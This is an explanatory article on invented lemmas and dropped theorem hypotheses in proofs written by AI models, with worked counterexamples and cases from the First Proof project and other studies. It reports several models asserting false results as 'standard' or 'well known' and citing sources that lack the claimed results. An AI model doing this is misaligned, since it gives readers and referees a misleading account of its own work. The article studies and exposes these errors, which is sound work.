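# Invented lemmas and dropped theorem hypotheses in proofs written by AI models

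## What are invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses?

An invented lemma is an auxiliary claim that a mathematical proof relies on and asserts without a valid proof or a source that contains it. A dropped hypothesis is a condition of a real theorem that a proof neither states nor checks when it applies the theorem. People have always made both mistakes, but they have become a practical concern because AI models now write long research proofs in ordinary prose, and many of those proofs are correct. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research, reported that its best entrant had solved nine out of ten problems. A reader therefore can't dismiss such a proof outright and has to find the bad step if there is one.

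This kind of error can be hard to find. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring complaint from referees in the project's June round that the AI solutions handled routine parts meticulously but glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result.

### Theorems, proofs and the models that write them

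A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved. Most theorems have the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". The conditions are the theorem's hypotheses, and what follows is its conclusion. For example, a continuous function on a bounded interval that includes its endpoints has a largest value. If the interval excludes its endpoints, this can fail. On the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the function f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as you like but never reaches it, so it has no largest value. Some continuous functions on that interval do have a largest value, but the theorem doesn't show which ones.

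A proof is a chain of steps from the hypotheses to the conclusion, where each step follows from earlier ones or from results already proved. A lemma is a smaller theorem used along the way. A claim is load-bearing if the rest of the proof does not reach its conclusion without it. Mathematicians writing for each other often skip steps and trust the reader to fill them in. This habit can make invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses hard to notice, because an omitted step looks the same on the page whether or not anyone could supply it.

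A language model produces a proof the way it produces any other text. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. The program samples one, appends it and repeats. No step in this loop checks whether a lemma exists or whether a theorem's conditions hold. A model can write out such a check, but it generates the check by the same process. Liu warns that an AI system "writes just as fluently when it is wrong".

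Many systems therefore put the model inside a harness, a program that calls a model many times, for example to draft, criticise and repair a proof. In Rethlas, one of the harnesses that Liu describes, one agent drafts a proof and a second agent referees it without having seen the first one's reasoning. The loop runs until the second agent reports no critical errors and no gaps. The second agent is an AI checker, a language model asked or trained to find errors in a proof, including missing hypotheses. The output is still a natural-language proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose that no proof assistant has checked. Lean, the stricter alternative, is a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. It is usually used with Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

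### One false claim and two ways to get it wrong

A series is a sum of infinitely many terms. It converges if its running totals settle towards a fixed number, and diverges otherwise. Consider this claim:

> If Σaₙ converges and bₙ tends to 1, then Σaₙbₙ converges.

It looks safe. Far enough along, multiplying by bₙ barely changes a term, and if all the aₙ are positive the claim is actually true. In general it is false. Take

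aₙ = (−1)ⁿ/√n and bₙ = 1 + (−1)ⁿ/√n.

The aₙ alternate in sign and shrink steadily to zero, which is enough to make their sum converge (to roughly −0.605). The bₙ tend to 1. Now multiply:

aₙbₙ = (−1)ⁿ/√n + 1/n.

The first part is the convergent series again. The second is the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows past every bound because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms add more than another 1/2, the next eight do too, and so on. A convergent series plus a divergent one diverges, so their sum diverges. It grows slowly, with a running total of about 6.9 after a thousand terms and about 13.8 after a million, so someone running a quick numerical check might not suspect a problem.

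Suppose a model, halfway through a longer argument, needs Σaₙbₙ to converge. It might invent a lemma, in this case a false one, that multiplying the terms of a convergent series by factors tending to 1 preserves convergence, and then continue without proving it.

Or it might write "by Abel's test, Σaₙbₙ converges". Abel's test is a real theorem, but it requires that Σaₙ converges and that the sequence bₙ is both bounded and monotone, meaning that it never decreases or never increases. The sequence in the example begins 0, 1.71, 0.42, 1.5. It is bounded, but it keeps rising and falling forever, so the proof has dropped the hypothesis that bₙ is monotone.

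The proof of Abel's test shows what that hypothesis is for. Write Aₙ for the running total a₁ + … + aₙ. Rearranging the sum gives

a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ = Aₙbₙ + A₁(b₁ − b₂) + A₂(b₂ − b₃) + … + Aₙ₋₁(bₙ₋₁ − bₙ).

The term Aₙbₙ converges because both factors do. (A bounded monotone sequence always converges.) The remaining terms are running totals, which stay bounded, times the jumps in b. If b only moves in one direction, the sizes of its jumps add up to the distance between b₁ and bₙ. That distance is bounded, so the remaining terms form a convergent series. This step fails in the counterexample, where the jump from bₙ to bₙ₊₁ has size 1/√n + 1/√(n+1). Over the first million terms those jumps add up to nearly 4,000, although b stays between 0 and 1.71.

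Dropped hypotheses and invented lemmas are closely related. For example, Abel's test without its monotonicity hypothesis implies the false claim in the box above. But readers have to check the two faults differently. They can find a dropped hypothesis by looking up the theorem and comparing its conditions with the case at hand. An invented lemma has no source to look up, so they must find a proof or a counterexample from scratch.

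Faults can also be explicit or implicit, a distinction that comes from Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*. An explicit fault includes a phrase such as "standard" or "well known" that signals an appeal to outside knowledge, while an implicit fault has no such phrase. "It is well known that such factors preserve convergence" is explicit; "since bₙ tends to 1, Σaₙbₙ converges" contains the same invented lemma and is implicit. One model proof that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee read relied on a false equivalence between two probability measures and included the sentence "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." A simple phrase search can catch that, but for a bare "by Abel's test", somebody has to compare the theorem's conditions with the situation in the proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suspect that implicit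 faults are more common than explicit ones in the strongest models.

### A failed proof is not a false theorem

If aₙ stays the same but bₙ becomes 1 + 1/n, then Σaₙbₙ converges by Abel's test, because bₙ decreases steadily. A proof that used the invented lemma to reach this conclusion would still fail, because the lemma is false, but adding one line about bₙ decreasing would give a correct proof. With the original zigzagging bₙ, no added line can fix the proof, because the conclusion is false. An invented lemma may also be true but unproved, or it may be an open problem, in which case nobody yet knows whether the argument can be completed by proving the lemma.

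*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's proof that fails in this way. The task was to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. This is true and was proved long ago. The model showed that a shortest curve, if there is one, must have constant curvature and hence be a circle. It then concluded that the circle is the shortest curve without showing that a shortest curve exists, a gap the expert reviewer marked as fatal. An old joke by the mathematician Oskar Perron shows why. Let N be the largest whole number. If N were greater than 1, then N² would be larger still, so N = 1.

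People make the same mistake. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) is a mathematician's account of submitting a long paper to a number theory journal, where a reviewer advised formalising the argument in Lean before submitting it elsewhere. The mathematician spent months doing so, with AI coding agents typing most of the code, and found a gap in the proof.

### Errors that look similar

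A fabricated citation is a reference to a paper or theorem that does not exist or does not give the result the proof needs. It often accompanies an invented lemma, as when a proof cites a made-up "Theorem 4.2" in a made-up paper for the false series claim. But either can occur without the other. A proof may cite the wrong paper for a true theorem, which is bad scholarship but leaves the logic intact, or it may introduce an invented lemma with only "it is well known" and no citation.

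An arithmetic slip is a wrong calculation inside a sound plan. For example, someone working through the counterexample might square (−1)ⁿ/√n and get 1/√n instead of 1/n. The conclusion still holds because Σ1/√n also diverges. Other slips invalidate the proof. Redoing the calculation finds both kinds, and neither involves a missing theorem.

Invented lemmas are hardest to distinguish from gaps that any expert could fill. The counterexample uses the fact that Σ(−1)ⁿ/√n converges. A proof that states this without naming the alternating series test omits a justification, but no competent reader would mind. Kong and colleagues call an error recoverable if it needs a minor correction or a little extra justification, and fatal if it breaks the whole chain of reasoning. The referees in Abouzaid and colleagues graded similarly, with "minor revisions" for errors that an author can readily correct and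 "major revisions" for a flaw that takes significant work to address. Whether an unproved step is an invented lemma or a fillable gap therefore depends partly on the reader's skill, and experts will sometimes disagree.

### The names that studies use

Researchers have not settled on common names for these errors. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee coined "premise smuggling" after reading mathematicians' comments on failed AI answers to the questions in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts failed proofs of school and undergraduate problems into ten named types and a catch-all category. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label individual steps of prose proofs as training data for AI checkers. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) classifies errors planted in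 proofs, and *GTBench* (2026) covers wrong answers in graph theory.

| Study | Name | What it covers | Corresponding fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Bhattacharjee | Premise smuggling | A non-trivial claim without proof or citation; in their examples, also a real theorem outside its hypotheses | Both |
| Guo and colleagues | Hidden assumption | A theorem or operation whose hypotheses the proof has not established or stated | Dropped hypothesis |
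| Guo and colleagues | Vague argument | Intuition, a picture or the word "obvious" in place of a justification | Invented lemma or fillable gap |
| Kong and colleagues | Theorem misapplication | A theorem whose prerequisites the proof violates or does not verify | Dropped hypothesis |
| Kong and colleagues | Unjustified logical leap | A non-trivial intermediate conclusion without adequate proof | Invented lemma |
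| Kong and colleagues | Unjustified assumption | An extra condition that the problem does not contain | Neither |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Unjustified assumption | A claim without support from the preceding steps | Invented lemma |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Theorem misapplication | A lemma whose hypotheses do not hold as stated | Dropped hypothesis, in principle |
| *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* | Misapplied theorem | Incorrect preliminaries, or the wrong theorem altogether | Dropped hypothesis, among others |
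| *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* | Logical gap | A broad class that takes in many unjustified claims | Invented lemma, among others |
| *GTBench* | Hallucinated definition | A theorem, lemma or concept that does not exist or is misstated | Invented lemma; a misstated theorem may be a dropped hypothesis |

"Unjustified assumption" is the most misleading term in the table because two studies use it differently. Kong and colleagues use it for adding a condition that the problem doesn't state. For example, if a proof about the series above began "let bₙ be decreasing", Abel's test would apply correctly, but to an easier problem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use the term for a claim introduced without any support. Because the definitions differ, the two studies' figures can't be meaningfully added together.

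The label "theorem misapplication" does not reliably indicate a mathematical error, at least in *LeanPRM*. It belongs to a group of failures in the Lean version of a proof rather than in the mathematics. An AI judge reread 30 of the steps with this label and found 26 of them correct and justified in prose, which suggests that the label mostly caught trouble with Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the whole group from their data. The definition in Kong and colleagues includes cases where a theorem's conditions hold but the model never verified them. Writing "By Abel's test" with bₙ = 1 + 1/n, without checking the conditions, would qualify, although nothing false follows from it.

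The line between premise smuggling and citation fabrication is blurry. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee separate the two because a smuggled premise has no citation to check. Yet they classify a model's appeal to a "standard Howe-vector existence result" as fabrication. According to the mathematician who posed the question, that result has never held. The model called the result standard but named no paper, so this looks like an explicit invented lemma.

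Datasets also differ in how they count errors. *GTBench* assigns each wrong answer exactly one failure type, while Guo and colleagues allow several per proof. *LeanPRM* can count a true step as an error if its justification is inadequate. ProcessBench, an older collection of solutions with marked errors, does so only when the omission affects whether the solution is valid. A true but unproved lemma can therefore count as an error in one dataset but not in another.

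## What goes wrong when a theorem is used where its hypotheses fail?

The first three examples below are textbook illustrations of dropped hypotheses, and the later ones come from proofs that AI models wrote.

### Illustration: exchanging a limit and an integral

The dominated convergence theorem lets you swap a limit with an integral under one main condition:

> Suppose fₙ(x) → f(x) for every x, and some function g with a finite integral satisfies |fₙ(x)| ≤ g(x) for every n and x. Then ∫fₙ → ∫f.

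The functions must also be measurable, as they are throughout this section. A proof that omits the dominating function g might read: "Since fₙ(x) → 0 for every x, dominated convergence gives ∫fₙ → 0."

On the interval from 0 to 1, let fₙ equal n for 0 < x < 1/n and 0 elsewhere. For any x > 0, fₙ(x) is 0 once 1/n ≤ x, and fₙ(0) is always 0, so fₙ(x) → 0 for every x. But the region under fₙ is a rectangle of width 1/n and height n, so every integral is 1. The integrals therefore tend to 1, while the integral of the limit is 0.

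No g with a finite integral is at least as large as every fₙ. For x from 1/(k+1) up to 1/k, the function fₖ equals k, so g must be at least k on that piece. The piece has width 1/k − 1/(k+1) = 1/(k(k+1)), so it adds at least 1/(k+1) to the integral of g. The integral over all the pieces is therefore at least 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is the harmonic series without its first term and diverges.

If the rectangles have height √n instead of n, the proof can be repaired in one line with g(x) = 1/√x. Wherever fₙ isn't zero, x < 1/n and so √n < 1/√x, and the integral of 1/√x from 0 to 1 is 2. With height n/ln n (for n ≥ 2) there is again no integrable g, yet the integrals equal 1/ln n and tend to 0. A proof that cites dominated convergence without checking for g then reaches a true conclusion by an invalid route. If a proof only needs an inequality and the functions are never negative, Fatou's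 lemma gives ∫f ≤ lim ∫fₙ whenever that limit exists, without requiring g.

A grading prompt in *Discover and Prove* (2026), a framework for automated theorem proving in Lean, gives an unexplained exchange as its example of a "justification gap", a milder category than a "critical error", which breaks the logical chain. That classification seems right for height √n, but for height n the same sentence is a critical error.

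In a proof in Kong and colleagues, a model made a related mistake. It wrote that a series solution converges uniformly, without establishing the compatibility conditions this requires. Uniform convergence means that the largest error anywhere tends to 0, and the conditions typically make the starting data agree with the boundary data. If a rod starts at temperature 1 while ice keeps both ends at 0, the usual solution is a sum of sine waves, and every partial sum is 0 at the ends. But the starting temperature right next to the ends is 1, so the largest error at time zero never falls below 1, however many terms you add.

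### Illustration: a minimum that no point attains

The theorem that a continuous function on a bounded interval with its endpoints has a largest value extends to other spaces, and to smallest values:

> A continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its minimum.

A set is compact if every sequence of points in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. In ordinary n-dimensional space, every closed and bounded set is compact. So a continuous function J that tends to infinity with |x| attains its minimum, because you only need to search a large closed ball. This argument fails in infinite-dimensional normed spaces, where closed balls are not compact, but it is an easy mistake to write there that "J is continuous and tends to infinity with |x|, so it attains its minimum."

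The space ℓ² consists of infinite sequences x = (x₁, x₂, …) for which |x|² = x₁² + x₂² + … is finite. On it, let

J(x) = (|x|² − 1)² + x₁²/1 + x₂²/2 + x₃²/3 + …

This J is continuous, never negative, and tends to infinity with |x|. Let eₖ be the sequence with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. Then J(eₖ) = 1/k, so J gets as close to 0 as you like. It never equals 0, because the sum at the end vanishes only if every coordinate is 0, and then the first term is 1.

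Compactness is the missing condition. The vectors eₖ all lie in the unit ball, but any two are √2 apart, so no subsequence converges. A numerical experiment would not show this, because J restricted to the first N coordinates does have a minimum, 1/N − 1/(4N²), at a multiple of e_N. As N increases, the minimiser moves to the new last coordinate.

A repair has to stop near-minimisers from shifting to later and later coordinates, and replacing each xₖ²/k by k·xₖ² does this. The sum is then at least |x|², so with r = |x|² the whole expression is at least (r − 1)² + r, which is never below 3/4. The vector e₁/√2 gives exactly 3/4, so it is a minimiser.

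The isoperimetric proof from Kong and colleagues has this gap, because the model assumed that a shortest curve exists. The proof's last step correctly began with "If C is a minimizer", but its conclusion omitted that condition. The reviewer also noted a sign error in an earlier step but marked it as recoverable.

One can fix the proof by showing that a shortest curve exists, which takes real work, or by avoiding the question. Adolf Hurwitz found a way to avoid it. Trace a curve of length L and area A once at constant speed, counterclockwise, while t runs from 0 to 2π, and shift it so that x averages to 0. Since the area is ∫xy′ dt,

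L²/2π − 2A = ∫(x′² − x²) dt + ∫(x − y′)² dt.

The last integral can't be negative because it contains a square. The integral before it can't be negative either, by Wirtinger's inequality for periodic functions that average to 0. So L² ≥ 4πA, with equality for the circle, though this argument replaces the earlier proof rather than repairing it.

### Illustration: two solutions where a proof counts one

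Many arguments identify an unknown function by showing that it solves the same equation as a known one. They rely on a uniqueness theorem, usually the Picard–Lindelöf theorem:

Consider y′ = f(y) with a given starting value y(0). Suppose f is Lipschitz near that value, meaning that for some constant L, |f(y) − f(z)| ≤ L|y − z| for all nearby y and z. Then the equation has exactly one solution for a short time.

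A careless version replaces "Lipschitz" with "continuous": "The right-hand side is continuous and y = 0 is a solution, so it is the only solution."

The equation y′ = 2√|y| with y(0) = 0 has infinitely many solutions for t ≥ 0. The constant function 0 is one, and y = t² is another, since its derivative 2t equals 2√(t²). A solution can also stay at 0 until any time c ≥ 0 and then follow (t − c)². The right-hand side is continuous but has no Lipschitz constant near 0, because such a constant L would have to satisfy 2√y ≤ Ly, or L ≥ 2/√y, for every small positive y, and 2/√y grows without bound as y approaches 0.

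The proof of uniqueness uses the Lipschitz constant L to limit how fast two solutions can separate. Suppose y and z both solve the equation, and let M be the largest gap between them up to time h. The gap starts at 0 and grows at a rate of at most LM, so M ≤ LhM. If h is less than 1/L, then M must be 0. This argument needs a finite L, because otherwise no positive h meets that condition.

Changing the starting value to y(0) = 1 repairs the argument. Solutions never decrease, so they stay at 1 or above, where |2√y − 2√z| = 2|y − z|/(√y + √z) ≤ |y − z|. The Lipschitz condition therefore holds with L = 1, so (t + 1)² is the only solution for t ≥ 0.

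### A model's error that one line fixes

Some dropped hypotheses in model proofs are just as easy to restore, as in another example from Kong and colleagues. The distribution function F(x) of a random quantity X is the probability that X is at most x. When random quantities Xₙ converge in distribution to X, their distribution functions satisfy Fₙ(x) → F(x) at every x where F is continuous. A model took these limits at two points, z − δ and z + δ, without ensuring that F is continuous there.

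Without the condition, the conclusion can fail. Let Xₙ always equal 1/n, so the limit X is always 0. The probability that Xₙ is at most 0 is 0 for every n, so it does not converge to the probability that X is at most 0, which is 1.

Still, most arguments of this kind work for any small δ, which makes the repair easy. F never decreases and stays between 0 and 1, so it has at most countably many jumps, and one can choose δ so that F is continuous at both points. Kong and colleagues list this example under "incomplete argument" rather than theorem misapplication.

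### A theorem about paper, applied to a band that stretches

In First Proof's second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues gave referees a test for telling small errors from large ones. A solution needs only minor revisions if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. The submissions on Problem 2 include one misquoted result that passes this test and one misapplied theorem that clearly fails it.

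Giving a paper strip of width 1 and length β a half-twist and gluing its short ends makes a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz, who posed the problem, had already proved that if such a band sits smoothly in space without crossing itself, then β is greater than √3, about 1.73. The theorem assumes that the map from the flat band into space is isometric, meaning that it preserves the length of every curve. Anyone holding a piece of paper takes this for granted, because paper bends but doesn't stretch.

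Problem 2 removes that hypothesis. The solver cuts the band into triangles, each with one edge on the band's boundary and two edges that cross the band. A "squeeze map" sends a triangle to a flat triangle in space, shortening its boundary edge and lengthening the other two. The solver must show that √3 is still the exact threshold for bands built from squeeze maps.

Submission 2D took the lower bound from Schwartz's theorem, as though the theorem covered "any embedded ruled Moebius band" (a ruled surface is one made of straight line segments). But the theorem assumes an isometric map, which keeps all three edge lengths of a triangle. A squeeze map changes all three, so the hypothesis fails on every triangle. As the editors noted, the borrowed claim was essentially what the problem asked the solver to prove.

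The lower bound is true, and the other three submissions proved it by adapting Schwartz's argument. Schwartz's solution uses two straight segments across the strip whose images in space are perpendicular, lie in one plane and don't cross. The map lengthens both segments, and a comparison with a trapezoid on the flat strip then gives √3. The argument works for squeeze maps because it only needs lengths to change in the right direction, not to stay the same. Fixing 2D would therefore mean redoing the proof of the theorem it cited. The other half of 2D, the construction of bands with β close to √3, was only a vague heuristic, and the editors rejected the submission.

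Submission 2C misquoted a different result. It credited Michael Sadowsky with a smooth isometric Möbius band, but Sadowsky's construction has only one continuous derivative. Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver published a smooth one in 1977, so citing their work instead fixes the step. The referees kept 2C at minor revisions.

### "Almost everywhere" becomes "everywhere"

Problem 5 of the same batch is also about uniqueness, but for probability distributions. It concerns a string with both ends fixed at height 0. Tension straightens the string, random noise shakes every point, and an upward push acts only where the height is exactly 0. A probability distribution μ over shapes is an invariant measure if, when the starting shape is drawn from μ, the shape at any later time also has distribution μ. The problem is to determine whether this motion can have more than one invariant measure.

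Submission 5C handled existence correctly. For uniqueness, it cited a result about the resolvent R(u, A), the probability that a string starting in shape u has a shape in the set A at a random time. The result concerns absolute continuity, the property that R(u, A) = 0 whenever μ gives A probability 0. According to the referee whom Abouzaid and colleagues quote, the result gives this property for every u outside an exceptional set to which μ gives probability 0, but 5C dropped that condition and claimed the property for every u.

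A light switch that nobody touches shows why absolute continuity from almost every starting state does not guarantee a unique invariant measure. "Off with probability 1" is an invariant measure. A switch that starts off stays off, so absolute continuity with respect to this measure holds from the off state, which is almost every starting state under the measure. But "on with probability 1" is also invariant. The on state has probability 0 under the first measure, so the almost-everywhere statement doesn't cover it. If absolute continuity held from every starting state, the second invariant measure could not exist.

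The strong Feller property is a standard way to get from "almost every" starting shape to "every" starting shape. A random motion has this property if the expected value of any bounded measurable function of the later shape depends continuously on the starting shape. R(u, A) then varies continuously with u, so if it is 0 for almost every u and μ gives every open set of shapes positive probability, it is 0 for every u. For this string, though, the push at height 0 is too irregular for the usual proofs of the property. Jonathan Mattingly, one of the mathematicians who posed the problem, pointed to an earlier paper that described the strong Feller property as seemingly out of reach. Submission 5C had named absolute continuity from every starting point as the "key point", but justified it with the incorrect citation. All three referees recommended rejection.

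The stronger claim was true. Submission 5A, by another system, proved a new estimate on the upward push and used it to show that the string's distribution at a fixed time is absolutely continuous with respect to the Gaussian measure that is invariant when there is no push. The invariant measure in 5C is that Gaussian measure reweighted by a factor between 1 and e², up to a constant, so both measures give probability 0 to the same sets. The estimate in 5A therefore supplies what 5C was missing. It is also the central technical step of 5A's proof, which all three referees rated essentially flawless, so fixing 5C means solving the hard part of the problem.

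### A twist that reverses the answer

In a proof by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, the dropped condition led to a false conclusion. The proof answers Question 2 from First Proof's first batch, which Paul Nelson posed. The question concerns an integral over matrices, but the smallest case needs only p-adic numbers, a number system in which two whole numbers are close if a high power of the prime p divides their difference. In that case the integral is

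∫ W(y) χ(y) ψ(−Qy) |y|^(s−1/2) dy

over the nonzero p-adic numbers, with a measure that respects multiplication. The function χ is multiplicative, so χ(ky) = χ(k)χ(y). The factor ψ(−Qy) is the twist, a complex number of size 1 that rotates as y changes. The number Q depends on how finely χ varies. Must there be a single W that makes the integral finite and nonzero for every χ and every s?

Without the twist, no single allowed W makes the integral nonzero for every χ. Any allowed W satisfies W(ky) = W(y) when k is close enough to 1, and some χ varies finely enough that χ(k) ≠ 1 for one of these k. Substituting ky for y leaves the integral unchanged but also multiplies it by χ(k), so the integral must be 0.

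The twist breaks this argument because ψ(−Qy) changes too. For example, let χ(1) = 1 and χ(2) = −1 on the nonzero remainders modulo 3. The plain sum χ(1) + χ(2) is 0, but if you multiply the two terms by the rotations e^(−2πi/3) and e^(−4πi/3), the sum becomes −i√3. In comments in Abouzaid and colleagues, Nelson identifies the one-dimensional integral as this kind of sum, called a Gauss sum. The answer to the actual question is yes, because Nelson's solution shows that for matrices of every size, a single W works, and that with a suitable partner function the integral is a nonzero constant that doesn't depend on s.

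Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found that the Gemini proof used an integral formula of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika as if the twist had no effect. The formula is real, but it covers the untwisted integral. This proof and the other Gemini proof they audited for the same question both reached the wrong answer, "No", so neither can be repaired.

### A strategy that no added condition can save

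Models also dropped a compactness hypothesis on Question 7 of the first batch. Shmuel Weinberger had asked whether a certain kind of group containing an element of order 2 can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover has the rational homology of a point. Models tried to rule this out with a fixed-point lemma. By the classical Lefschetz theorem, a continuous map from a suitable compact space to itself fixes some point if a certain number computed from the map isn't 0. The models' lemma had no compactness condition. Weinberger's counterexample, in Abouzaid and colleagues, is a shift of the real line, which moves every point even though the number, as the models defined it, is −1. The same false lemma appeared in an attempt with web search and in one without.

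Other attempts relied on the Euler characteristic, which for a finite shape is the number of vertices minus edges plus faces, and so on. A double cover of a finite shape has two copies of every piece, so its Euler characteristic is twice the original. An infinite shape has infinitely many pieces, so mathematicians define its Euler characteristic through homology instead. Weinberger described a double cover in which both spaces are infinite and both have Euler characteristic 1, so applying the doubling rule would give 1 = 2.

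Restoring the missing condition wouldn't have helped the attempts that Weinberger examined. Apart from the false lemma, they used only the facts that the manifold is a finite complex (a space built from finitely many pieces) and that it satisfies Poincaré duality, a symmetry in its homology. Work by Fowler provides spaces that have both properties, at least in rational homology, and whose fundamental groups are of the kind in the question. An argument from those two facts alone would wrongly rule out these spaces too.

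## What do invented lemmas look like, and where in a proof do they appear?

An invented lemma often appears at the hardest point of the problem, and if you grant it, the rest of the proof tends to be short and correct. It can be stated anywhere in the proof, including as background in the opening lines, as a numbered lemma, or in the last paragraph. In submission D on Problem 6 of First Proof's second batch, the model solved an easy case and then, as Abouzaid and colleagues report, used an unjustified claim at the end to "declare victory".

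### A lemma that is true one dimension lower

Question 1 of the first batch, posed by Martin Hairer, concerns two ways of choosing a random function on a three-dimensional box where anything that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite face.

The Gaussian free field is a sum of waves whose heights are drawn independently from bell curves. A wave of frequency k has variance about 1/(1 + |k|²), so finer waves tend to be smaller. The Φ⁴ ("phi-four") measure weights each function Φ by a factor of roughly exp(−¼∫Φ⁴), which makes large values less likely. It describes a simple quantum field that interacts with itself. The functions are so rough that ∫Φ⁴ is infinite, so constructing the measure requires subtracting infinite corrections through a limit.

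Two probability measures are equivalent if they give probability 0 to exactly the same sets. They are mutually singular if some set has probability 1 under one measure and 0 under the other. Hairer asked whether the Φ⁴ measure is equivalent to the measure you get by adding a fixed smooth function ψ, not identically zero, to every random function. The two measures are mutually singular, so they are not equivalent.

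The "fundamental result in constructive field theory" from the first section is the claim that the Φ⁴ measure is equivalent to the free field. The Gemini 2.5 Flash proof that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited starts from it, and the wrong answer then takes three valid steps:

1. The free field is equivalent to its own shift by ψ, by a theorem of Cameron and Martin.
2. If the Φ⁴ measure is equivalent to the free field, then the shifted Φ⁴ measure is equivalent to the shifted free field.
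3. All four measures are therefore equivalent to each other, so the answer is yes.

This would be a good proof in two dimensions. Hairer's commentary in Abouzaid and colleagues confirms that the Φ⁴ measure and the free field are equivalent in a finite volume in two dimensions, but mutually singular in three. The false lemma is therefore a real theorem stated for the wrong dimension, which is much like dropping a hypothesis.

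A rough calculation gives the dimension at which the change happens. In d dimensions, with d above 2, the free field's values at two points a small distance r apart have covariance of about 1/r^(d−2). The variance of ∫Φ⁴, after the usual correction, adds up the fourth power of this covariance over all pairs of points. Points at distance r fill a shell of size about r^(d−1), so the total is finite only if 4(d − 2) < d, or d < 8/3. Hairer gives the same borderline. For the shift, the critical term contains Φ³ instead of Φ⁴, and the condition becomes 3(d − 2) < d, or d < 3. Three dimensions is therefore exactly on the borderline for Hairer's question and past the borderline for the model's premise.

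This calculation isn't a proof either because, as Hairer warns, a formula for a density can diverge while the measures converge. For example, the density proportional to exp(−n cos(nx)) on the interval from 0 to 1 oscillates more wildly as n grows, yet the measure approaches the uniform distribution. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni instead proved singularity by constructing an event that distinguishes the shifted measure from the original.

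A second Flash run produced a different false claim at the same point. The claim, labelled "a standard result", was that the corrected cube of the free field has a finite average against any smooth function. In three dimensions the cube's covariance behaves like 1/r³, which is not integrable, and Hairer points out that the cube does not define a random distribution.

Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which are stronger models, made similar errors in First Proof's own tests. Hairer saw the false equivalence there too. On Question 2, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro chose a suitable W and correctly reduced the problem to finding a partner function V that makes one integral nonzero, which Paul Nelson calls the key point. It then relied on the false Howe-vector result from the first section to supply V. Question 8 asks whether one can smooth a certain kind of surface made of flat faces. One attempt smoothed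 the surface correctly near each vertex but then asserted that the edges and the vertices have disjoint neighbourhoods, which is impossible because every edge ends at a vertex.

### A comparison lemma as hard as the problem

Problem 3 of the second batch concerns independent coins that each land heads with probability p. The coins have weights that add up to 1, and X is the total weight of the coins that land heads, so its average value is p. The task is to find every p for which the chance that X ≥ p is at least p, whatever the weights.

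With a single coin, the probability is exactly p. With three equal weights, the inequality fails for every p between 1/3 and 1/2, because X needs at least two heads to reach p. At p = 0.4, the chance of that is 0.352, which is less than p. With two equal weights, the inequality fails for every p between 1/2 and 1. Milojević and Sudakov (2026), who posed the problem, conjecture in *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean* that the inequality holds for all p up to 1/3.

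The case p = 1/n has a short proof, credited to Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz. If each weight is thrown at random into one of n boxes, the total in any one box has the same distribution as X. Since the weights add up to 1, at least one box must hold 1/n or more. Every box has the same chance of holding that much, so that chance is at least 1/n.

For p = k/n, Milojević and Sudakov choose k of the n boxes at random. They then need the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which states that if n ≥ 4k, any n numbers with a nonnegative sum have at least C(n−1, k−1) subsets of size k with a nonnegative sum. That is a fraction k/n of all subsets of size k. By June 2026, mathematicians had proved only a weak form of the conjecture, which gives the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

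Submissions B and C nevertheless went for the whole range up to 1/3. B came from a harness built at UCLA around GPT-5.5 Pro, and C from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. Both relied on a comparison lemma, which reduces arbitrary weights to equal ones, and an estimate for equal weights. In outline, the argument is

P(X ≥ p) ≥ (the smallest P(average of k coins ≥ p) over all k) ≥ p.

The comparison lemma gives the first inequality and the estimate gives the second. Together, the two inequalities nearly complete the proof. Each submission attributed both lemmas to the literature, but Abouzaid and colleagues report that the results do not seem to be in B's cited sources and are not in C's.

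The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to B's comparison lemma. C's version contains a strict inequality, and the referees noted that weakening it to a non-strict one would yield a form of an open conjecture by Endre Csóka, probably at least as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. They rejected both submissions.

*Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets* (Fokkink, Meester and Pelekis, 2020) describes Csóka's conjecture in terms of gambling. A gambler splits a fortune of 1 among independent bets that each succeed with probability q, and wants the total staked on winning bets to reach some target t ≥ q. Csóka conjectured that the best strategy is always to split the money equally among some number of bets. Problem 3 connects to this conjecture if we count tails instead of heads. X < p exactly when the weight on tails is more than 1 − p, so a lower bound on the probability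 that X ≥ p gives an upper bound on the probability that the weight on tails exceeds 1 − p. Problem 3 needs the case where q = 1 − p and the target is only just above q. For p up to 1/3, the paper's results cover that case only when p = 1/n, which the box argument already covers.

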